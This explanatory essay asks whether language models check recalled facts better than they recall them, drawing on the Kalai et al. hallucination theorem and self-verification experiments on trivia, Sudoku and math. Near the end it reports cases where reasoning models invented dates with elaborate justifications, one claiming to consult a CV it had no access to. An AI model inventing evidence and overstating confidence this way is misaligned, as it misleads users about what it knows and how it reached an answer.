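# Why verifying a recalled fact may be no easier than recalling it

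## What it means to check a remembered fact

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Some of its answers are false, and the false ones usually sound like the true ones. An obvious remedy is to have the model check its answers. This relies on an old and general hope that checking an answer takes less work than finding it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of training methods that rely on the same hope, in which a model writes many answers, judges them itself, and then learns from the ones that passed.

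Sudoku is the standard example. To solve a puzzle, a person tries digits against the rules and backs out of dead ends. To check a finished grid, the same person only looks along each row, column and box for a repeated digit. Factoring works in a similar way. Asked which two prime numbers multiply to give 3,127, most people would have to try one divisor after another. Told that the answer is 53 and 59, they can multiply and see. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), gives the case of two primes of 1,000 digits each: a computer confirms the right pair in a split second, and the hard part is recovering the pair from its product. (How hard such problems are can change. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did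 not name the systems. Multiplying two primes stays quick either way.)

These checks take little work because the candidate, meaning the answer being judged, contains what the checker needs. To check a finished grid for repeated digits, the checker has to know the rules but not how the solver filled it in.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei gives the examples of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking often means doing the addition again, and claiming that a novel diet is healthy, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key lets anyone mark a mathematics competition.

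### Paris without an atlas

A person with an atlas can easily check the statement "Paris is the capital of France" by looking it up. Without the atlas, the checker has to remember which city is the capital, just as the person answering the question did, because nothing in the statement itself shows that it is right.

Language models often have no outside source to consult. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts et al., 2020) compares a system that searches documents to a student taking an open-book exam. A model with no outside source is more like a student taking a closed-book exam, who must memorise everything beforehand. Closed-book answering and closed-book checking are therefore done without documents, search or other tools. Researchers call producing an answer to an open question *generation*, and judging a candidate answer *verification*.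 When a model judges its own earlier answer, the task is *self-verification*.

In both tasks, the model draws on knowledge stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The model can better predict what follows "The capital of France is" if its weights link France to Paris. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025), researchers proposed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, stores such relations in its weights. Later work has looked for the mechanism. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which a mention of Michael Jordan produces a pattern of activity that represents him inside the model. In this case, certain weights connect that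 pattern to patterns representing facts about him, which the model then adds to its running computation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these connections to the wiring of a switchboard, laid down in training and fixed afterwards.

To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every word piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It has no separate mechanism for checking facts, so it answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" the same way, except that the likely next words are now "Yes" and "No". *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally defines the generator and the validator as one model under two different prompts.

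*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that the literature uses "the" generation-verification gap, meaning how much better a model is at verifying than at generating, to cover quite different things. A *computational* gap arises where finding a solution takes more computation than testing one, as with Sudoku. A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone cannot produce a name but can pick it from a list. The paper also describes an *aesthetic* gap, as when people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Davidson and colleagues call solving provably harder than checking for many computational problems. That is a little strong, since the general question, P versus NP, is still open. But the belief that solving is harder has a worked-out theory behind it, and none of that theory applies to recalling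 or checking that Paris is the capital of France.

Song and colleagues expected no useful gap between a model's ability to check facts and its ability to recall them. They reasoned that a model's ability to answer a trivia question depends only on whether training gave it the relevant fact, so a check by the same model would add little. Davidson and colleagues give reasons to expect a gap. A yes/no verdict is a choice between two words, whereas an answer may run to several words, and the model can get any of them wrong. Learning to tell right answers from wrong ones is also generally an easier statistical problem than learning to produce right ones. And psychologists have long found that people recognise more than they can recall. Another possible reason is that the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", unlike the open question, puts the word "Paris" into the input, where it can activate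 whatever the weights associate with Paris.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Song and colleagues are right that a closed-book check adds no new information about the world, but experiments are needed to show whether checking helps a model make better use of the information already in its weights.

### Four ways to ask

A check can take several forms, and the form affects the result. In a yes/no check, the model sees one candidate answer and accepts or rejects it. *RankAlign* (2025) pairs every open question with a yes/no question, so the same answer gets one score as a continuation of the open question and another as a candidate in the yes/no question. In a multiple-choice check, the model sees several candidates and selects one. In a third form, the model's judgment is a numerical score. Song and colleagues had models rate answers from 1 to 10 with a written justification.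 They also had models label answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" and used the probability of "Correct" as the score, which turns a yes/no verdict into a graded one. In another set-up, they paired answers in a knockout tournament and had the model choose the winner of each pair.

The remaining form of checking is to *ask again*, in the same or different words, and compare the answers. The question need not include a candidate answer, so strictly speaking the model generates a second answer rather than verifying the first. The comparison measures how consistent the answers are. A model that gives five different birthplaces for one politician plainly cannot reliably recall the birthplace. Agreement is weaker evidence that it can, because a model can repeat the same mistake five times.

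### A birthday in a 30-day month

Subtracting a model's score on open questions from its score on yes/no or multiple-choice questions is a flawed way to measure the gap between recalling a fact and verifying it, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a model has retained only that a person's birthday falls in June. Asked for the date, it can do no better than pick one of June's 30 days at random, so it is right 1 time in 30, or 3.3%. Now suppose it must choose between two dates, the true one and one drawn at random from the other 364 days of the year. In 335 of the 364 cases, the wrong date is outside June and the model rejects it. In the other 29, both dates are in June, so the model guesses and is right half the time. Its score is 335/364 plus half of 29/364, or about 96%.

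A reader who saw only the two scores might conclude that the model knows the birthday and has trouble expressing it. But it knows exactly as much in the one case as in the other, and what it knows is the month. The question got easier. How much easier depends on the wrong answers that the experimenter supplies:

| Task | Score from blind guessing | Score from knowing the month |
|---|---|---|
| Name the date | 0.3% | 3.3% |
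| Choose between the true date and one random other date | 50% | 96% |
| Choose between the true date and three random other dates | 25% | 89% |
| Choose between the true date and another date in June | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting the guessing score only partly fixes the comparison. The model still scores 46 points above chance when it picks between two random dates but only 3 points above chance when it names a date itself, even though its knowledge is the same in both cases. In the last row, where the wrong dates come from the right month, the apparent skill at checking disappears.

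Davidson and colleagues make the same point by noting that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than it can reject "London". Their measure of verification subtracts the highest score a model could get by giving every candidate the same answer. If nine in ten of the candidates that users bring to a model are correct, a model that accepts them all scores 90% without any knowledge of the facts, so only accuracy above 90% counts. With an even mix of true and false candidates, the threshold is 50%.

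People show the birthday effect too, in a milder form. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, asked 25 students 63 trivia questions. The students at first recalled 16.1% of the answers. When they failed to recall an answer twice, they later picked it from four options 33.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of this apparent recognition may be elimination, with partial knowledge ruling out some of the options. The students had also written down any partial details they could think of, such as that the lead actor in *Frasier* was balding. They had more correct details for the questions they went on to get right than for those they got wrong, and incorrect details went with wrong choices. So they probably did not simply recognise about 12% of the missing answers and guess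 the rest, although that would give the same score.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a language model's score reflects both what the model knows and the demands of the task. Producing an answer and choosing between options draw on the same probabilities, but choosing needs less precise ones. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give Sydney a probability of 60%, Canberra 10% and Perth 2%. If given no options, it will usually answer Sydney. It will correctly choose Canberra over Perth, but will fail again if the options are Canberra and Sydney. Hu and Frank tested number patterns and trick questions, not stored facts, and found that the advantage of choosing over producing was largest in the less capable models. They also cite experiments by Peter West and colleagues in which models were better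 at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that this may be because the experimenters deliberately made the wrong options hard to rule out.

Questions with several right answers, such as Wei's example "Name a Dutch soccer player", add a further complication. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* notes that generators have to divide their probability among the right answers, so if a model has learned fifty players' names, each one is unlikely to appear. The same model could assign full probability to "yes" when asked about each of the fifty. A low probability of producing an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has low confidence in it. *RankAlign* avoids part of this problem by measuring whether the candidates that score high as continuations also score high under the yes/no question, instead of comparing accuracies.

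### Three questions about checking from memory

One kind of checking is judging a candidate answer that someone else supplies, as when a user asks whether a claim is true. The model that knows only the month does well at this if most false candidates come from other months.

A model that can judge candidate answers supplied by other people may still be unable to improve its own answers by checking them. The birthday model has only the month, June, to go on, so every date it names is in June. When it checks an answer, it can test only whether the date is in June, so it approves every answer it gives, although 29 in 30 are wrong. To catch the error, it would need the same knowledge it lacked when it answered. Self-verification can help only where the check uses information that the first answer did not.

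In discussing what it would take to confirm one memory by another, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Asking a language model about the same fact twice is similar if both questions draw on the same stored associations. But if the wording of a question, its direction, or the text before it affects which associations the model uses, a second question may recover a fact that was in the weights but that the first question missed.

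## The Is-It-Valid proof: judging statements and producing them

A model that cannot tell a true birthday from a false one can name birthdays correctly only by luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem, which is the best formal support for the view that producing true statements is at least as hard as judging them. The paper argues informally that a model that produces only true statements has, in effect, already judged whether each statement it might make is true.

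The theorem implies that a model that judges statements poorly will also produce poor answers. Haupt (2025), in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a Stanford seminar, summarizes this as "limits of classification mean limits of generation". The converse does not hold, because a model can judge statements well and still answer poorly. This asymmetry determines much of what we can conclude from the theorem about self-verification.

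### A judge made out of a generator

The theorem is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. A base model gives some probability to every statement it might produce. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the statements in E, which is how often it would produce a falsehood when writing freely. They assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, and expect the falsehoods in real text to raise the error rate.

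The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, is to say whether a statement is true or false. A coin toss decides which kind each test item is. On heads, the item is a true statement, drawn as often as it occurs in the kind of text the model learned from. On tails, it is a false statement from the error set E, with every error equally likely. A judge that gives the same verdict every time is wrong on half the items.

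A statement is judged valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This requires neither a second model nor asking the first one a yes/no question. With 364 possible errors, the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The threshold is tied to the task because each error has a 1/|E| chance of being drawn when the coin lands on tails.

### The bound and its terms

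The theorem relates the two kinds of failure:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the judge gets wrong. The factor of 2 is there because a judge that guesses blindly is wrong half the time, while a model that blindly produces an answer when hundreds of wrong ones are available is wrong nearly all the time.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is only 1/364. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, the term equals 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions. For questions put to a model as prompts, the theorem has the same form, but the term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest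 number of wrong answers to any question.

The last term, δ, measures a mild kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and the facts. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that the judge accepts and the share of the true text that the judge accepts. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where the average forecast chance of rain should match how often it rains.

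They also explain why δ should be small in a base model. If the two shares differed, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by one factor and rescaling the total to 1 could improve the model's predictions. A model trained to even a local optimum can't be improved this way. As evidence, they reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after further training.

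A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, however badly it judges. Vempala (2025) raises this apparent counterexample in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper. The theorem still holds because such a model has a large δ. If the training text always gives a date, a model that always declines puts all of its probability on a sentence that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound disappears. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) are inevitable, since a model can abstain. The bound is therefore more informative for base models than for the chatbots that companies make from them.

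### Why the bound holds

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a falsehood or reject a truth.

Each falsehood comes up in the Is-It-Valid task with probability 1/(2|E|), because the coin must land on tails and the draw must then pick that one error out of |E|. The judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice the probability that it comes up. So accepted falsehoods add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

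Rejected truths take one more step. Suppose that the truths the judge rejects make up 40% of the true text. They are then 20% of the test items, and doubling that gives 40%. If δ is zero, the model also puts 40% of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to true statements, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 40% must therefore go to falsehoods. If the model's share below the threshold differs from the true text's share, the amount going to falsehoods can be lower by up to another δ. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the bound.

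### A birthday the model never learned

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A model with no information about the birthday would behave in roughly the same way.

Suppose that a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. (Leave out "I don't know" for simplicity.) That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which comes up half the time, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then

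2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364, or about 99.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%. The two figures differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The same reasoning applies to every birthday missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues imagine someone drawing each of these birthdays at random after training ends. The delay changes nothing, because the model could not have used the dates anyway, but it makes clear that the judge can do no better than chance on these facts.

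To estimate how many such facts there are, they use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of this result, for text produced without a prompt, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The newer paper also shows that this minimum can't be raised much, because a program that memorises every birthday it sees and guesses the rest, declining as often as the training text does, also has an error rate of about 20%.

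For facts like these, Song and colleagues were right to expect nothing from self-verification.

### A birthday the model has wrong

Now suppose the model assigns most of its probability to a wrong birthday. It gives that date a probability of 0.7 and the true date 0.2, and it spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 363 dates. When asked for the birthday, it is wrong 80% of the time.

The same model is very accurate as a judge. It gives each of the 363 unlikely dates a probability of about 0.03%, far below the threshold, so it correctly rejects them all, and it correctly accepts the true date. Its only mistake is to accept the favourite wrong date. That date is one of 364 false items that are equally likely to be tested, and it comes up in 1 of every 728 tests, so the misclassification rate is about 0.14%.

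The judge accepts two dates, to which the model gives 0.9 of its probability. In the true text, the true date alone accounts for everything, so the accepted dates have a share of 1. That makes δ equal to 0.1, and the bound is

2 × 1/728 − 1/364 − 0.1 = −0.1.

An error rate cannot be negative, so we learn nothing from the theorem here. Under the theorem, the same model could be right 99.86% of the time when judging statements and wrong 80% of the time when generating them.

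Poor calibration only partly explains why the bound is so far below the actual error rate. Kalai and colleagues have a version of the theorem without δ, for questions with exactly one right answer. Applied to this model with its best threshold, it gives a minimum error rate of 1/365, or 0.27%. This is true but of little use, since the actual rate is 80%. The bound is also loose for the model that knows only that a birthday falls in June, even though δ is zero for that model. The judge accepts all 30 dates in June, so it misclassifies 29 of every 728 items, or 4%. The bound is then 7.7%, while the actual error rate is 96.7%.

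### The falsehoods a model finds plausible

The problem is that Is-It-Valid draws its false candidates at random, and the model usually assigns a low probability to a random date. When a model checks its own answers, the false candidates are the wrong dates it has just produced, which tend to be dates to which it assigns a high probability. The table shows how the judge treats false dates from each source.

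| What the model believes | Accepts the true date? | Random false dates accepted | Its own false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dates are equally likely | No | 0% | 0% |
| All dates in June are equally likely | Yes | 8% | 100% |
| One wrong date has 0.7, the true date 0.2 | Yes | 0.3% | 87.5% |

If the model in the last row answers 100 times, on average 70 answers are the favourite wrong date and 20 are right. The judge accepts all 90 of these and rejects the remaining 10, which are other wrong dates. Since 70 of the 90 accepted answers are wrong, filtering lowers the error rate only from 80% to 78%. The judge classifies 30% of the model's own answers correctly, compared with 99.86% of the Is-It-Valid items.

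A stricter threshold would make things worse. The judge uses the same probabilities that generate the answers, so it ranks the candidates in the same order as the generator. Any threshold low enough to accept the true date, at 0.2, also accepts the wrong date, at 0.7, and a threshold between the two accepts only the wrong date. If the model always gives its most probable answer, no threshold can make it give a different one, and the most the judge can do is reject every candidate.

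Such a check can still help pick out questions on which the model is only guessing, though it is much worse at catching a settled mistake. In the first row of the table, the judge rejects every answer the model gives, so a system using the judge could reply "I don't know" instead. Kalai and Vempala note that other researchers have detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities or by asking it further questions, which they consider consistent with their theorem. Even an ideal predictor built to match the statistics of text would produce falsehoods, but it might still be able to recognise many of them.

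A well-calibrated model would be right about 70% of the dates to which it gave a probability of 0.7, and the mistaken birthday is an example of the other 30%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives evidence from programming that models' errors do cluster. The researchers had three models write many programs for each task, grouped the programs that behaved alike, and measured how evenly the wrong ones spread over the groups, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. The scores were 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 12% of the cases where a model wrote at least one correct program, a wrong group was larger than any correct one. As with the mistaken birthday, the right answer was available but a wrong one outranked it. Programs are not stored facts, so the 12% is not an estimate for birthdays, but it does show that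 the example is not far-fetched.

### Objections to the theorem

*paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern, based on the abstract and introduction, that the reduction might be trivial. Any model that gives probabilities to sentences becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold, so it is unsurprising that the classifier's errors are related to the generator's. This is a fair description of the proof, which takes less than a page. The proof is still useful because it gives a definite minimum error rate for facts that a model never learned. But it shows little about self-verification, because its judge is just the generator's probabilities with a threshold and so has no information that the generator lacks.

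The same author doubted that purely random facts are the main cause of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also attribute hallucinations to models too weak to represent a pattern, problems too hard to compute, questions unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in that text. One of their examples is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is not one of the last two words. For the same reason, it cannot judge which ending is right.

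A more serious objection in the post is that the paper seems to overlook cases where a model knows the right answer, or could know it, but training has discouraged it from giving that answer. The post's author raised this as something to look for in the rest of the paper. Such errors count towards the theorem's error rate, but the theorem does not distinguish them from errors caused by ignorance. The distinction is crucial for anyone hoping to gain from verification, because a check can only bring out knowledge the model already has.

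In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott objects that language models learn to produce fluent language, so nobody should expect them to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. The proof makes a judge out of any model's probabilities, even if the model has learned only fluency. It does not assume that the judge will do well, and the bound applies if it does badly. Abbott's point is more an explanation of why a judge might do badly than a fault in the theorem.

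### Judges outside the proof

People who want a model to check a fact usually ask it directly rather than compare the fact's probability with 1/|E|. The theorem does not relate the probability of "Yes" after "Is her birthday 4 March?" to the probability of "4 March" after "When is her birthday?". A model could give the wrong date when asked for her birthday and still answer "No" when asked whether that date is right. The argument that no threshold can displace the model's favourite answer therefore fails for prompted checks. Song and colleagues used trivia to test whether prompted checks do any better on a model's own answers.

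Reasoning is another way around the bound. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the bound applies to the final answers of a model that reasons before it answers, but it does not limit a judge that reasons separately about each candidate. They give an example in which reasoning helps. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. But that answer can be worked out from the word itself, just as a finished Sudoku grid can be checked without outside information, whereas a birthday cannot be worked out from a name. In a test described in the LessWrong post, a later DeepSeek model was asked for Kalai's birthday with extended reasoning switched on, and it still invented a date, with more elaborate justifications. Once the question offered the option of saying it did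 not know, it did so, with or without the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they did not know without being offered the option.

A judge can also be a separate model, trained on statements that people have marked as true or false. It may have learned facts that the generator did not, in which case its judgments add new knowledge and the check is no longer self-verification. If both models learned from the same text, the judge will be no better than the generator on birthdays missing from that text. For facts that the text does contain, the judge might use the evidence differently and reject a date that the generator would give.

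Verification has most to offer for facts that appear several times in a model's training text, such as the titles of published articles. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about such facts. Models still invent article titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that one cause is a model's limited room to store what it reads. Checking will not recover a title that did not fit into the weights. If the title is in the weights and the model still gave a wrong one, the theorem leaves open whether a differently worded question would find it.

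## Filtering a model's own trivia answers and Sudoku solutions

Song and colleagues had models check their own answers to trivia questions, where the researchers expected checking to add little, and to Sudoku puzzles, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check.

### Keeping the answers that pass

Song and colleagues used base models because further training can already include some self-improvement. They put four examples in each prompt to show the model the task. The model wrote 128 answers to every question, choosing words randomly enough for the answers to differ, and then judged each answer once. For trivia, it judged with a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the answer's score was the probability of "Correct".

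They then filtered the answers in two ways, keeping either the highest-scoring fifth of the answers to each question or every answer that scored at least 0.8. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question, of which 40 are right and 60 are wrong. If 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones pass the check, 32 right and 48 wrong answers remain. The accuracy is still 40%, so the gap is zero. However strict the check is, the gap stays at zero if right and wrong answers pass equally often. If only 40% of the wrong answers pass, 24 of them remain alongside the 32 right ones. The accuracy rises to 57%, and the gap is 17 points. Right answers now pass twice as often as wrong ones, which doubles the odds of a right answer from 2:3 to 4:3.

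The filter can help only with questions to which the model gives both right and wrong answers. If all 128 answers name the same wrong city, the top-rated fifth will name it too. The gap therefore measures whether a model can choose well among its own answers to the same question. Being able to tell which questions it can't answer would not increase a model's gap.

### Trivia and Sudoku compared

The trivia test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The Sudoku test used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, each with a single solution. The table gives results for Qwen-2, a family of models from Alibaba, with sizes in billions (B) of weights. The trivia changes are for the filter that kept the best fifth.

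| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Change after filtering (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Change after filtering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 | 0.66% | −0.09 |
| 1.5B | 13.87% | +0.04 | 0.62% | +0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09% | +0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45% | +0.28 | 8.82% | +16.99 |

Filtering by its own verdicts barely raised the largest model's accuracy on the trivia questions, from 41.45% to 41.73%. If all the questions were alike, that rise would mean that right answers passed the filter only about 1% more often than wrong ones. With the fixed cut-off of 0.8, the same model's accuracy fell by 0.05 points. Across the 21 models from six families that Song and colleagues tested on these questions, the biggest gain under either filter was the 0.79 points in the table, and the biggest loss was 2.31 points.

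On Sudoku, filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. By the same rough calculation, correct grids passed between three and four times as often as incorrect ones. The smaller models gained nothing, although a grid is easy to check in principle. Their prompt even listed the rules and included a worked example that checked the given digits, rows, columns and boxes in turn. Size alone was not enough either, since Meta's Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points but its earlier Llama-3 70B lost 0.84. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of text in which people check mathematics but very little in which they check Sudoku grids.

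This makes the trivia result harder to interpret, since a gap of zero could mean either that the answer contains nothing to help a checker or that the model is too weak to use the help it contains. The 72B model evidently checked Sudoku well, but it reasoned in writing before judging a grid, whereas it had to judge a trivia answer in one word.

Song and colleagues also tried the one-word check on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, which offers a fairer comparison. Keeping the top-rated fifth of the solutions raised the accuracy of the four Qwen-2 models by 2.4 to 5.3 points. So the one-word check can work, at least when the candidate is a worked solution with steps the model can inspect. But the method is erratic, and accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the same problems for the 14B model in the older Qwen-1.5 family.

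The trivia grading may also have hidden a small gap, because it counted an answer as right only if it was on the question's list of accepted answers. If a model gave a correct answer that wasn't listed and then approved it, the experiment recorded the approval as a mistake.

### Choosing the best of several answers

In an earlier study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed models several of their own answers at once and asked them to choose the best. They compared the accuracy of the chosen answer with that of an answer drawn at random from the same set. One of their four tests was TriviaQA, a collection of open trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory.

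On trivia, choosing among their own answers lowered accuracy by an average of 0.99 points across 14 models. The average fell only because one small model, Llama-2 7B, dropped from 37.1% to 20.2%. The other 13 models gained about 0.2 points on average. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate, went from 79.9% to 80.1%.

These results support Song and colleagues on trivia, but they do not suggest that trivia is an exception, because the average change on GSM8K was also negative, at −0.76 points. The only two statistically significant gains in the experiment were on trivia, where Llama-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 2.1. The test had nearly 18,000 trivia questions, enough to detect small effects.

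To check whether a better prompt would help, Jiang and colleagues also gave three Llama-2 chat models two or three times as many examples and, in another version, examples with written reasoning. The change on trivia stayed between −1.8 and +0.2 points. This weakens the objection that Song and colleagues would have found a gap if their models had reasoned about the trivia answers, though the Llama-2 models were weak even for 2024.

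Two models did clearly better at choosing, with Flan-T5-XXL gaining 5.8 points on trivia and Flan-UL2 gaining 4.2. Their makers trained them largely to fill in missing stretches of text, whereas most language models learn only to predict what comes next. Jiang and colleagues suspect this difference in training matters, but warn that the Flan models also differ from the others in training data and other ways. If their suspicion is right, the absence of a gap in the other models partly results from how developers usually train models and does not follow from the nature of recall.

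In a further test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with correct answers to other trivia questions. A model asked who wrote a novel might then see the right name next to the name of a river. The models scored far higher at choosing an answer than at answering the question themselves. They could evidently follow the instructions and pick from a list, so their difficulty was in telling the right answer from their own mistakes.

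### Verifier gain on nine benchmarks

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. In the earlier example, 32 right and 24 wrong answers passed, so the precision is 57%. The solver's accuracy is 40%, so the verifier gain is 17 points, the same as the gap.

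The two measures can differ when there is more than one question. Suppose a model always names the right capital for one country and always gives the same wrong birthday for one politician. When it checks its answers, it accepts the capital and rejects the birthday. The gap is zero, because filtering cannot improve the answers to either question. But Lu and colleagues pool the answers to both questions, so the precision is 100%, the accuracy is 50% and the verifier gain is 50 points.

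Verifier gain is based on the idea that a user could keep asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues assume that the solver has at least some chance of answering correctly, which is not true for the politician's birthday. They compared verifier gain with the real improvement for 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found a close relationship. But part of the verifier gain on factual questions may reflect a model's ability to tell which questions it cannot answer. That ability is useful if the model is free to decline, but it does not supply the missing fact.

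Most of the paper's results on verification come from 21 models with further training, all of which reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and the better solvers did not gain more from it than the weaker ones. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Having a model from a different family check the answers helped more.

The newest models in the experiment, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues think this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, compared with 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

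Gains were also larger on Sudoku, mathematics problems and a type of logic puzzle called 3SAT than on tests of knowledge. Matrix multiplication had low gains, like the knowledge tests, although it requires no facts about the world. In both cases, the obvious way to check an answer is to produce it again. (A quick randomised test for matrix products exists, but a model that simply repeats the multiplication does not benefit from it.) So the gain seems to depend on whether the candidate answer offers a shortcut for checking it, and recalled facts are one kind of case in which it does not.

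Lu and colleagues say their results confirm and extend the trivia finding. The extension is weaker than it sounds because their knowledge tests are multiple-choice. The options include the right answer, so solving the question is already partly recognition. When the model then checks an answer, it sees one of those options again. Even if recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it, this comparison would be unlikely to show it.

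In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and found that strong models' mistakes were much harder to detect. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. In the examples they examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models reasoned consistently from an early mistake.

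They also found that verifiers accepted right answers to easy problems more readily than right answers to hard ones. One reason may be that a verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the candidate. Its own answer is more likely to be wrong when the problem is hard, and it then rejects a correct candidate. Checking a recalled fact this way is just a second attempt at recall. Their knowledge questions were also multiple-choice, with up to ten options, so they do not test this directly.

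Checking can even be less accurate than solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports this for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they often missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. They judged more accurately when given explicit criteria.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the opposite for difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models judged the individual steps of their own solutions, and they agreed with human experts more often than the steps were correct. They therefore did better than they would have by approving every step, since their agreement with the experts would then have equaled the share of correct steps. Unlike a birthday, a mathematical step can be checked against the steps before it.

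### Newer models on open questions

The models in the trivia experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and Lu and colleagues found that they often check their work as they reason. If this checking helped with recall, longer reasoning should produce more correct answers to factual questions.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this with 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered open questions from memory with varying amounts of reasoning. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Some reasoning can still be better than none. The Gemini models improved when they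 had enough room to finish their reasoning, though extra reasoning beyond that point added little.

More reasoning did affect how often models answered. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reasoned for longer about questions from the SimpleQA test, 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, it began with a tentative guess that a researcher had received an honour in 2005. It then wrote about consulting a CV, which it had no way to do, and became "fairly sure" of the date without any new evidence. The date was wrong.

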